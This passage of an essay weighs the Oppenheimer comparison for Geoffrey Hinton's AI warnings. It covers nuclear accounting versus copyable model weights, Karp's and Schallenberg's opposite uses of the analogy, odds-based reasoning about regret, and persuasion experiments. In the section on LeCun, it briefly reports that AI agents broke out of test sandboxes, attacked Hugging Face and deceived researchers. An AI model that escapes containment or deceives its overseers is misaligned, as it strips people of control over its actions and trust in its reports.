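Oppenheimer called the bomb an evil thing in November 1945, after it had destroyed two cities, while Hinton is warning about a possible future catastrophe. Röhrlich notes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone the horror of nuclear war, and that no event has done the same for the idea that AI could threaten human existence. The comparison can make Hinton look guilty of deaths that haven't happened and make his warning look better established than it is.

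*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, suggests comparing AI with nuclear winter instead of a nuclear attack. Nuclear winter is a long period of cold and failed harvests that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. It is a better match in one important respect, because scientists know about it only from models and have good reason not to wait for direct evidence.

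People who expect governments to control AI after its first great disaster may be too hopeful. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people involved in early nuclear policy believed they couldn't prevent it, and the IAEA didn't exist until 1957.

The bomb's history also has a lesson about forecasts. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. According to The New Yorker, Stuart Russell was telling AI researchers this story as a warning in 2015. In the same article, Hinton gives 2070 as his earliest date for AI, so on this point he looks more like Rutherford than Oppenheimer. But the story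 shows only that a confident dismissal can be wrong, not how often that happens, because people rarely retell the dismissals that turned out to be right.

### Counting plutonium and copying weights

Hinton himself objected to the nuclear comparison in his interview with Metz. He said that countries have ways of finding out who else is working on nuclear weapons, whereas companies or countries could develop AI in secret.

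A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large and expensive plants can produce, and inspectors can check the stock by simple accounting:

material missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 40 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 102 kg, then 8 kg is missing, the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Measurement errors make the real calculation harder, but the principle is sound because stealing plutonium reduces the amount left at the plant.

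A trained network is a computer file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. A network with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The accounting used to detect missing nuclear material would show no loss after such a theft. The example of the bomb therefore doesn't show that inspectors could ever certify a country free of dangerous AI.

Training the largest systems, however, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Governments can count chips and find buildings, so Hinton was too pessimistic about the most powerful models, at least while training them needs so much hardware. The sound conclusion to draw from the bomb is that control has to begin before a model is trained, because the finished model is a file that can be copied.

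When Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, he proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for an international AI agency. According to Röhrlich, President Eisenhower suggested the IAEA in 1953 to limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear technology respectable and to secure America's leading position in it. A company that asks for an international AI agency may have similarly mixed motives, which is a reason to examine its proposal carefully but doesn't make the agency a bad idea.

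### Opposite lessons from one history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use the nuclear comparison to draw lessons for governing AI. In public debate, people have used the comparison to argue both for and against building AI weapons.

Alex Karp runs Palantir, whose software helps American and allied forces select targets. In July 2023, a few days after Nolan's film opened, he published the essay *Our Oppenheimer Moment* in the New York Times. Karp (2023) quotes both "technically sweet" and "known sin", and grants that fears about AI are "not unjustified". He wants barriers that stop AI programs from connecting themselves to electrical grids, defence networks or air traffic control. But he thinks halting development would be misguided because America's adversaries "will proceed", and he complains that many engineers will write software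 to place advertisements but not for the Marines. He acknowledges that Palantir has a stake in the debate. Meyer (2023), in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, saw many reasons to be cautious about Karp's argument.

Karp ends with the letter that Einstein and Szilard sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, which asked for watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action on a bomb. He doesn't mention that in 1945 Szilard petitioned against using the bomb. The letter was reasonable at the time, but it is awkward support for Karp, since Germany never came close to building the bomb it warned of. A writer for Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, added that people had once predicted permanent American superiority in nuclear weapons too. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Karp hasn't changed his mind, and in a 2025 book extract he called for "a new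 Manhattan Project".

Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, used Karp's phrase for the opposite purpose. In April 2024 he chaired a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with very little human involvement. *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024) reports that he told delegates from 144 countries, "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation," and warned that the time for prevention was running out. In a written submission to the United Nations, Austria said more cautiously that this "could be" the Oppenheimer moment.

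Many of the countries involved favoured banning autonomous weapons that people can't control and strictly regulating the rest. For ten years they had pursued this through a UN weapons convention that works by consensus, which allowed Russia and the United States to block binding limits. Austria and its allies therefore turned to the General Assembly. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (Kmentt, 2026) recounts that the Assembly passed a first resolution in 2023 and another in 2024 that arranged informal consultations. This progress was slow, given that the time to act was supposed to be running out.

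Karp and Schallenberg can both appeal to Oppenheimer because they have different years in mind. Karp compares the present to 1939, when there was a dangerous enemy and no bomb yet. Schallenberg's comparison is closer to 1945 or 1946, when the bomb existed and governments might still have prevented an arms race. The bomb's history can't establish which comparison fits AI today. That depends on facts about AI weapons, mainly whether rivals would stop developing them if America did and whether anyone could verify that they had stopped.

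People also disagree about what the Manhattan Project shows about scientists' influence. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece published on 4 December, concludes that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound responsibility. Martin and Halina point to scientists on the same project whom the government ignored. Both can be right. Scientists had a great deal of power as a group before the bomb existed, since no government could have built it without physicists. Individual scientists had very little power once it existed, and Rotblat's departure from the project hadn't noticeably slowed the work.

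### Hinton or the heads of the companies?

Altman made the comparison before anyone applied it to Hinton's resignation. In March 2023 he told Metz that "technology happens because it is possible", which Metz presented as a paraphrase of Oppenheimer. Altman also mentioned that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. An interviewer later asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Hassabis neither accepted nor rejected the comparison, and answered by calling for an international body like the IAEA. The article argues that the IAEA is the wrong model because AI is a general-purpose technology.

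Amodei was compared to Oppenheimer in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models more freely than the company would allow. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, imagines that a private company called McBombalds has built the atomic bomb. Its head, Oppenheimer, telephones President Truman to report a successful test, and Truman says he will buy the two bombs in stock. Oppenheimer says he isn't comfortable with attacks on cities and offers a bomb with a switch that disarms it near populated areas. McBombalds keeps its own bombs, which have no such limit. Torenberg admits that governments aren't always the best stewards of an invention, but thinks that anyone who would leave the decision to Amodei has to explain why he deserves that power.

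Torenberg's story about the bomb makes the question look easier than it is. A bomb is finished when the buyer collects it, and the seller can predict what it will do. If a company knows that its model is unreliable at choosing targets, its refusal is partly a warning that the product is defective. The story is also an argument against private ownership of such technology in general, which would be inconvenient for a firm that invests in AI companies.

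Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, makes almost the same joke as Torenberg, asking whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise money from investors and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. Galloway worries that such a company would sell to everybody, while Torenberg worries that it would refuse to sell to the government. Galloway calls it "obnoxious" for founders to discover the danger after becoming billionaires, but in the same article he quotes Hinton as a trustworthy guide to the risks.

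The heads of the companies fit Oppenheimer's role much better than Hinton does. Like Oppenheimer, they recruit the scientists, direct the work, deal with the government and know roughly what they are trying to build. Hinton was a vice president at Google, but he never ran anything like Los Alamos, and other people turned his methods into chatbots. He has more in common with the physicists of the 1930s whose discoveries made the bomb possible. One of them, Lise Meitner, helped to explain fission and then refused to join the Manhattan Project. A writer in Scientific American contrasts her example with Hinton's and Oppenheimer's talk of "technically sweet" work. The comparison with Meitner is also imperfect, since Hinton sold a company to Google and stayed there for ten years.

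Even for Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the comparison with Oppenheimer understates how much control they have over the technology. Oppenheimer didn't own the bomb, couldn't sell it and couldn't keep it from Truman once it worked, whereas the head of an AI company can still decide not to release the next model.

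## Why regret might make a warning more believable

Hinton has no model to hold back, so he can influence what happens with AI only by persuading other people. It therefore matters how credible they find him and whether his regret is a good reason to believe him.

Source credibility, meaning how far an audience trusts a speaker, depends on whether the speaker knows the subject and is honest about it. A used-car dealer, for example, may know what is wrong with a car and keep quiet. Inventing a technology is evidence of knowledge. Regret adds nothing to what the inventor knows, but it is evidence of honesty, because people don't usually enjoy admitting that their work may do harm. Journalists often appeal to both. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, an El País interview, Alpañés (2026) opened with the Oppenheimer line that Hinton used to repeat, and then wrote that Hinton admits to regretting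 his life's work to some extent.

### Testimony against interest

A statement that harms the speaker's own interests is testimony against interest. When a tobacco company's own chemist says that cigarettes cause cancer, nobody can attribute the claim to his salary, as they could if he worked for a maker of nicotine gum. American courts apply this idea when they accept a second-hand report of a damaging admission by someone who can't testify. Sensible people rarely make such admissions unless they believe them. They may still be wrong, and the argument fails if the admission did them no harm.

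Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability, shows how much a statement should change a listener's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the statement if the danger is serious ÷ chance of the statement if it is not)

The prior odds are the listener's odds before she hears the statement, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. Suppose, as an illustration, that she starts with a 20% belief that AI is a serious danger, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a pioneer would express regret and warn the public if the danger is serious, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The ratio of these chances is 3, so her odds become 3 to 4 and her belief rises to about 43%.

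Now suppose that a pioneer loses little by expressing regret, or that it brings him interviews and admiration. More pioneers would then express it when there was nothing to fear. If the chance of that is 0.20 instead of 0.10, the ratio falls to 1.5 and her belief rises only to about 27%. If a pioneer were equally likely to give the warning whether or not there was something to fear, her belief would stay at 20%, however moving he was.

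She should also consider how the story reached her, since reporters go looking for troubled inventors. Suppose 20 scientists are prominent enough to qualify, and each independently has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the danger is serious, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is almost 100%. Learning only that some pioneer has regrets would therefore raise her belief that the danger is serious from 20% to 22%. This is less of a problem with Hinton, who was already the field's best-known figure and whose opinion would probably have made news either way.

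### Does Bengio count as a second witness?

If Bengio reached his view independently and the same chances apply to him, his warning triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, and raises the listener's belief from 43% to 69%. But if Hinton persuaded him, she has to consider how likely Bengio was to join in once Hinton had spoken. Chances of 0.80 if the danger is serious and 0.70 if it isn't would raise her belief only from 43% to 46%.

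Bengio had signed the pause letter before Hinton spoke to the New York Times. AI Business reported that Hinton hadn't signed because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned. Bengio was the more cautious of the two that May. He told MIT Technology Review that he saw no solid argument against risks as large as the ones Hinton feared, but that "excessive fear can be paralyzing".

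ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already worried Bengio, but he credits Hinton's May 2023 talk at Cambridge with explaining why digital systems would overtake people. So he became worried partly on his own, but got one of his main reasons from Hinton. Both men were also reacting to the same chatbots, so if GPT-4's fluency misled one of them about how close machines were to human intelligence, it could easily have misled the other.

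### What the warnings cost

Hinton was 75 when he resigned from a part-time job, a decade after he and two students had sold their company to Google for $44 million. On the WNYC Studios programme, Joshua Rothman said that Hinton had no "real financial skin in the game", unlike Sam Altman. The presenter, David Remnick, immediately brought up the tens of millions of dollars. Remnick also remarked that the public had only very recently learned Hinton's name, though it had long known those of Bill Gates and Steve Jobs. Hinton gave up little by leaving and became far more famous. (His Nobel Prize was for much older work, so it was hardly a reward for the warning.)

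"Testimony against interest" is therefore a rather generous description of what he did. A better reason to trust him is that he had little money to gain or lose. A rich scientist near the end of his career doesn't need investors to think AI is safe, and he doesn't need grants to study whether it is dangerous. By resigning first, he also removed the most obvious reason to hold back. This makes him a more independent witness than most. But fame is also a reward, and the lower ratio of 1.5 may be closer to his case than 3.

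Bengio kept his post at the Université de Montréal but, by his own account, lost confidence in the value of his research. That may well have been harder than leaving Google at 75 was for Hinton, but an audience has only Bengio's word for it, whereas outsiders can check whether a scientist has dropped a promising project.

Employees who resign in mid-career usually give up more. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and warned that AI could kill everyone before 2030. 金融界's *本吉奥、辛顿分别就AI生存性风险发声* (2026), a machine-written digest on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Bengio responded by saying that scientists at the leading laboratories have a unique view of the most advanced models and have often noticed the risks months before the public gets access, so people should take them very seriously. Coxon's knowledge was more recent than Hinton's,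 since Hinton left Google in 2023. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it can't show that he was right about 2030.

On 8 October Bengio went further and urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, which build the most capable models. This might be good advice, but it would make later resignations harder to interpret. Someone who leaves because a famous scientist recommended it is a less independent witness than someone who left unprompted, and will face less disapproval from friends who share the same worries. The people who stayed would be the less worried ones, so their calm would be weaker evidence of safety. The advice also partly conflicts with his praise for insiders, because their special knowledge goes out of date once they leave.

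### LeCun's dissent

LeCun won the same Turing Award as Hinton and Bengio, so anyone who believes them because of their credentials has the same reason to believe him. He flatly disagrees with them. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for Fortune at the beginning of October, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

Yann LeCun gave some of his reasons in Seoul on 12 October, where he called an AI takeover science fiction. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he said today's systems mostly reproduce existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. He also said that engineers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers, and that because progress comes gradually and in many fields, no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule over people. He thinks developing AI with proper safety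 standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

The exception for software is large, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July exploited a software flaw to do it. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames such incidents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test their agents. That may explain how the agents got out, but not why they then deceived the researchers. In 2023 LeCun also pointed out that the smartest people are not the ones who dominate others. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a desire for power, but it doesn't answer Hinton's argument about subgoals, in which a system seeks control only because control is useful.

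LeCun has his own interest in believing that AI is safe and that language models are limited. He was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, and he now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to develop an alternative to language models. An audience that trusts Hinton more because he left Google should therefore trust LeCun a little less, though he may still be right.

The calculation should also include his denial. Suppose a pioneer has a 10% chance of flatly denying the danger if it is serious and a 30% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then one third, which exactly cancels one warning. A listener who had counted Hinton and Bengio as independent witnesses and reached 69% would return to 43%.

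### Building a system and forecasting its effects

All three pioneers might have the wrong kind of knowledge. In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) argues that a catastrophe nearly always has a long chain of causes across several fields, and that someone who understands one link doesn't understand the whole chain. American air accident investigators send a team of different specialists for the same reason. On engineered viruses, Cantrill would rather hear from people who synthesise viruses.

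He recommends a study of extinction risk by RAND, an American research organisation. Its researchers consulted 11 colleagues, six of them in biotechnology, and deliberately left out AI experts to avoid predicting how AI would develop. They asked instead what an AI would have to be able to do to cause each disaster. Somebody still has to judge whether AI will gain those abilities, and people who build neural networks are an obvious choice. Cantrill's objection is strong against Hinton's remarks about viruses or jobs. It is weaker against his fear that people will lose control of AI, which starts with how trained systems pursue goals, though even there Hinton's expertise doesn't extend to how governments and companies would respond.

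Cantrill's main example is Hinton's prediction about radiologists. In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that hospitals should stop training them. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and adding "It might be 10 years". Cantrill overstates this as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021, and leaves out the ten years. But Hinton did compare radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet.

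Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of radiologists working in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and carry out procedures. AI tools made scans cheaper and faster, so doctors ordered more of them. In addition, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay only when a licensed physician makes the final reading.

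Some of this was foreseeable. The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience in 2016 and found Hinton's argument compelling. But he and his co-authors later asked what radiologists do all day, which Hinton had not done. Their book *Prediction Machines* lists five jobs that people would keep in medical imaging, at least for a while, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine.

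Hinton has admitted the mistake, more fully each time. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He gave a better explanation in the podcast interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), saying he hadn't realised that cheaper readings would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who didn't much like people and took a job only interpreting scans. "I was way early because I didn't understand enough," he said. He still expects AI to do nearly all the reading eventually. He was less convincing when he called the prediction "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement, since Quiroz-Gutierrez places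 it at a machine learning conference.

People still use Hinton's prediction about radiologists against him, sometimes carelessly. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasted it with a shortage of 600 imaging technicians around San Francisco. Hinton's prediction wasn't about technicians, who operate the scanners but don't interpret the results.

### Hinton and Huang

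On his New York Times podcast on 23 September 2026, Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of causing disaster. Huang replied that the figure had no basis in research and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He also called such statements irresponsible (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*) and cited the advice to stop training radiologists as a failed prediction.

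Huang said that alarm itself does harm, for instance by putting young people off college. There is slight evidence for this in radiology. The writer in The New Republic, a doctor in training, knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October. Constantin reports that he said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He added that people had recently dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents talking to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened". The bus comparison is a good argument for taking a 10% risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the risk is 10%, which was Huang's objection. The reply also doesn't mention the radiologists.

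Huang has a point about the figure itself, and Hinton largely concedes it. In August Hinton told CNN that such estimates were a "wild guess", and in September he said that 10% was not unreasonable but that nobody knew how to estimate the risk properly. El País ran its October interview under a headline in which he put the chance of destruction at 1%. If that headline is accurate, listeners should treat his numbers as a way of saying the risk is worth worrying about. But Huang's own figure is no better founded. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, which would take far more evidence to establish than 10%. Huang also has much more money at stake than Hinton, because Nvidia sells most of its chips to people building AI.

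Huang's claim that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong ignores the one that made his name, that neural networks would work. Hinton's known errors also go in both directions. His date for AI outperforming radiologists at reading scans was too early, but in 2015 he expected AI no earlier than 2070, which now looks much too late. These errors make him an unreliable forecaster rather than a habitual alarmist. A listener using the odds formula therefore has reason to move the ratio closer to 1, because Hinton could be sincerely alarmed and mistaken again. *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* (Klenske, 2025) reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told a radiologists' conference in December 2025 that what people fear or hope from a new technology usually differs a great deal from what happens. That applies to LeCun's and Huang's hopes as well.

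### Guilt, vanity and self-image

Huang also suspects AI leaders of having "ulterior reasons" for their warnings. Such reasons are easier to imagine for the head of a company, who might want rules that hold back competitors, than for Hinton. A listener might instead suspect the pioneers of motives they don't notice in themselves. Someone who feels guilty may exaggerate a danger because warning people about it feels like making amends. Someone vain may like the idea of having invented something powerful enough to end the world, as von Neumann suspected of physicists who confessed their sins. Hinton's remark that the field would have lost only "a week or two" without him is some evidence against vanity in his case, though it also makes him less to blame.

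Bengio describes a bias in the other direction. He writes that researchers push away the thought that their work may do terrible harm, partly because a positive self-image gives them the energy to carry on.

If Bengio is right, a researcher who becomes alarmed has overcome a strong motive not to, which makes the alarm better evidence. But this argument applies mainly when a researcher first changes their mind. In early 2023, Bengio could think well of his career more easily if he believed AI was safe. Since then, he and Hinton have become known around the world for their warnings, and either would now be embarrassed to say the danger was a false alarm. A listener who has already taken their 2023 warnings into account should therefore raise her estimate of the danger very little when they repeat them, unless they also offer new evidence.

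## What experiments on converts and insiders found

The odds formula describes how listeners should react to a pioneer's regret, but it takes experiments to show how they actually react. Nobody seems to have run one on Hinton's or Bengio's regret. The closest experiment used an environmentalist who had changed his mind about genetically modified (GM) crops, and it gives little support to the idea that regret persuades people by showing that the speaker is sincere.

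### The Lynas experiment

Mark Lynas, a British writer who helped lead the campaign against GM crops, announced at a farming conference in Oxford in 2013 that he had been wrong. His talk is a conversion message, in which the speaker says they once believed the opposite. In the spring of 2017, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019, *Conversion messages and attitude change*) recruited 727 American adults and randomly assigned each to watch one of three extracts from a video of the talk.

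In the advocacy clip (90 seconds), Lynas made four points in favour of the crops. He said they need less insecticide, they have brought farmers in developing countries billions of dollars, farmers want them enough to have pirated them into India and Brazil, and the technology is safer and more precise than ordinary breeding. In the short conversion clip (83 seconds), he listed the opposite beliefs he used to hold, called them myths and then made the same four points. The explained conversion clip was more than twice as long and added his account of how he changed his mind, which began when he noticed that he was defending science on climate change while fighting it on crops.

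Participants then answered five questions about GM crops, such as whether they would be comfortable eating them and whether they would support a ban. The researchers combined the answers into one attitude scale with a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary) of 0.75. Participants also rated Lynas's sincerity, honesty, trustworthiness, reliability, accuracy and expertise on seven-point scales, which made up his credibility score. Finally, they rated the strength of each of his four arguments.

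The main analysis covered 597 people and compared each conversion clip with the advocacy clip:

| Difference from the advocacy clip | Short conversion clip | Explained conversion clip |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas's credibility, out of 7 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Strength of his arguments, out of 7 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Attitude change by way of credibility | 0.01 or less | 0.01 or less |
| Attitude change by way of argument strength | +0.15 | +0.15 |

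The last two rows come from a mediation analysis, which is used to look for the route by which a message affects people. The effect along one route is a × b, where a is how much the clip raised a rating and b is how much more favourable attitudes were for each extra point of that rating. For argument strength, this is 0.28 × 0.53, or 0.15, a fifth of a standard deviation. For credibility, it is less than 0.01 even with the longer clip (0.13 × 0.05).

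The 95% confidence interval for the argument route with the short clip runs from 0.04 to 0.26, so chance is an unlikely explanation. One interval for the credibility route, 0.002 to 0.023, also excludes zero as printed. But Lyons and colleagues call that effect non-significant, so the interval is probably missing a minus sign, and an effect that small would hardly matter anyway. They also asked whether Lynas seemed thoughtful, had gathered new information or had been manipulated by others, and found no effect through those answers.

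In *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, a summary from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which ran the experiment, Lyons says people who saw a conversion message had a more favourable attitude to GM foods than people who saw simple advocacy. This slightly overstates the result. A clip can also affect attitudes in ways the experiment didn't measure, and the estimates for those effects were −0.06 and −0.02, neither of them significant. With all effects included, the total advantage was 0.08 for the short conversion clip and 0.13 for the explained one, or between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper reports no significance test for these totals, and with an average of about 200 people per clip, differences of that size are hard to distinguish from chance.

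The evidence for the argument route is also weaker than it looks. Because the researchers assigned the clips at random, they can be fairly sure that the conversion clips made the arguments seem stronger, but not that this then changed attitudes. Participants answered the attitude questions first, and one item in the argument rating asked whether the argument had helped them feel confident about GM crops, which is almost an attitude question itself. Someone who already liked the crops would score high on both measures. The figures of 0.53 and 0.15 are therefore probably too high.

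### Why sincerity made so little difference

People who watched Lynas change sides rated him as barely more credible, whereas a larger gain would be expected if changing sides proved honesty. The estimate for the explained clip was 0.13, with a margin of error of about 0.22 either way, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest gain. But the result fits poorly with the idea that an admission that hurts the speaker works mainly by winning trust.

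Lynas may already have won whatever trust was available. A title card at the start of the advocacy clip introduced him as the author of two books on the climate crisis who was in favour of GM crops, a surprising combination. When asked afterwards, 54% of those viewers said he had changed his mind, although he hadn't mentioned it, compared with over 90% of those who saw a conversion clip. So the experiment compared viewers who were told about his conversion with viewers about half of whom had guessed it.

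In the conversion clips, Lynas also raised objections to GM crops and answered them. Lyons and colleagues cite earlier research in which two-sided messages like this persuaded people better than one-sided ones. A plant scientist who had never opposed the crops could have rebutted the same four myths, but no group watched one do so. The gain in argument strength may therefore come mostly from the rebuttal rather than from Lynas's change of mind.

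Changing one's mind is also different from being sorry. Lynas opened the original talk by apologising for having torn up GM crops, but the researchers list no apology among the contents of their clips. The experiment tests the effect of a speaker saying he has changed his mind, which is only part of what the newspapers report about Hinton.

If the result carries over to AI, the persuasive part of Hinton's story is his account of what he used to believe and why he stopped believing it. Listeners can judge his reasons, such as his argument about copies of a network. The headline "Godfather of AI regrets his life's work" reports his change of mind but omits the argument, so people who read only the headline can be persuaded only by who Hinton is.

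One result hints that conversion can earn trust from the speaker's own side. The explained clip did more for Lynas's credibility among self-described environmentalists, though the wider analysis that included this result was not significant. AI researchers are in a similar position with Hinton, since they share his field of work and often the optimism he had before 2023.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

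Older experiments give more support to the idea that an unexpected speaker gains credibility. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had participants read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued about how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anybody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but he did about as well as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

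Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken wrote in 1978 that listeners may suspect a speaker's background has kept him from seeing the other side, or that he is telling his audience what it wants to hear. In their experiment, students were more persuaded by a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment against a polluting company if they had learned beforehand that he had a pro-business background or was talking to a pro-business audience, because then neither suspicion could account for what he said. Hinton's decades of optimism and his departure from Google seem to protect him well against both suspicions.

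Lyons and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment by Donald Dutton that is even closer to Hinton's resignation. Participants found speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position more trustworthy than speakers who followed their organisation's line, and changed their opinions more after hearing them. In 1975 John Levine and Ronald Valle similarly found that people hearing warnings about alcohol thought better of a reformed alcoholic as a speaker than of a lifelong teetotaller.

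These results don't necessarily contradict the Lynas experiment. Listeners start out suspicious of a criminal talking about courts or a politician talking to voters, and hearing either one argue for a position they don't expect removes that suspicion. Lynas had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about crops, so there was less suspicion to remove. On this reading, regret would help a company head more than a retired professor, whom few people suspected of a commercial motive.

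Taly Reich and Zakary Tormala argued in 2013 that people who contradict their earlier opinions become more persuasive if listeners attribute the change to new information or more thought. Hinton explains his own change of mind this way. If a story dwells on his conscience, listeners may attribute the change to guilt instead, which does not obviously make his opinion better informed.

Trust in the speaker seems to matter more when people aren't paying much attention. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more when they had read six arguments, whether or not they liked the speaker. The other students changed their opinions more when they liked the speaker, and the number of arguments made no difference. The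 study tested likability rather than sincerity, but if the pattern is general, Hinton's regret will influence people who glance at a headline more than people who have to vote on a bill.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its source. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved. This is good evidence that readers can believe what they are told about a message's source without it changing how much the message persuades them, at least on topics where they have little reason to distrust anyone.

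### How Hinton differs from Lynas

Unlike Lynas, who came to support a technology he had opposed, Hinton came to fear one he had built. Lyons and colleagues warn that a shift from support to opposition might work differently. Hinton also has a maker's expertise, so an audience that believes him may be responding to that expertise or to his regret.

Lynas was also joining the scientific consensus. The US National Academies had reviewed the research and concluded that GM crops are as safe as conventional ones, and most experts agreed with him. Experts are more divided over Hinton's arguments, which Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, disputes.

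Genetic modification was also an unusually low-profile issue. Only 18.6% of the participants called it very or extremely important, and only 8.1% said they knew a lot or a great deal about it. People with weak opinions are easier to persuade, and most Americans had fairly weak opinions about GM crops in 2017. By late 2026, however, many had heard warnings about AI for more than three years and had made up their minds about it.

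### Tests of warnings about AI

Researchers have tested several AI warnings on the public, but they have rarely changed the messenger while keeping the message the same.

In April 2023, shortly before Hinton left Google, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, showed 350 Americans one of seven news items about AI and extinction. It asked them before and after to name things that could cause human extinction. After an article in The Economist, 52% of readers gave AI more prominence than before. The figure was 48% for each of the items from CNBC and CNN and for an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran campaigner on AI risk, and around 30% for two Fox News items. The Observatory suggested that well-known people and professors in the CNBC, CNN and Time items may have helped. But the outlets, arguments and lengths also differed,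 and with 50 people per item, the gap between 48% and 30% could just about be due to chance.

Two of the items appeared in Time, so the comparison between them is slightly cleaner. Yudkowsky's essay raised readers' average estimate of the risk of extinction by 11 percentage points. An article by Otto Barten, who founded the Observatory, and Roman Yampolskiy, a professor of computer science, raised it by about four points. Yampolskiy's academic post evidently didn't give the article much of an advantage, although Yudkowsky's essay was also much more frightening.

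*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer to comparing types of insider. AI experts were randomly assigned to read one of four texts. Three were by Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor; Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth was a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. But the texts also differed in content, since Joy writes mainly about other technologies and Aschenbrenner tells a vivid story about the near future. If one group had become much more worried than another, the study couldn't have shown whether the author or the text was responsible.

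In an online experiment on AI's environmental impact, it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, but whether the message was positive or negative clearly changed support for regulation. Neither speaker had built the technology or regretted anything, so the result is better evidence about professional status than about remorse.

Appeals to authority can backfire. In an informal poll, about 500 Americans each read one of eleven arguments that AI threatens humanity, and the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising their estimates of the danger. This is probably because it put the experts' estimate at around 5%. The participants' average was 24% before they read anything, so many of them would have found the experts' figure reassuring. Hinton's 10% to 20% could have the same effect on an audience that already expects worse.

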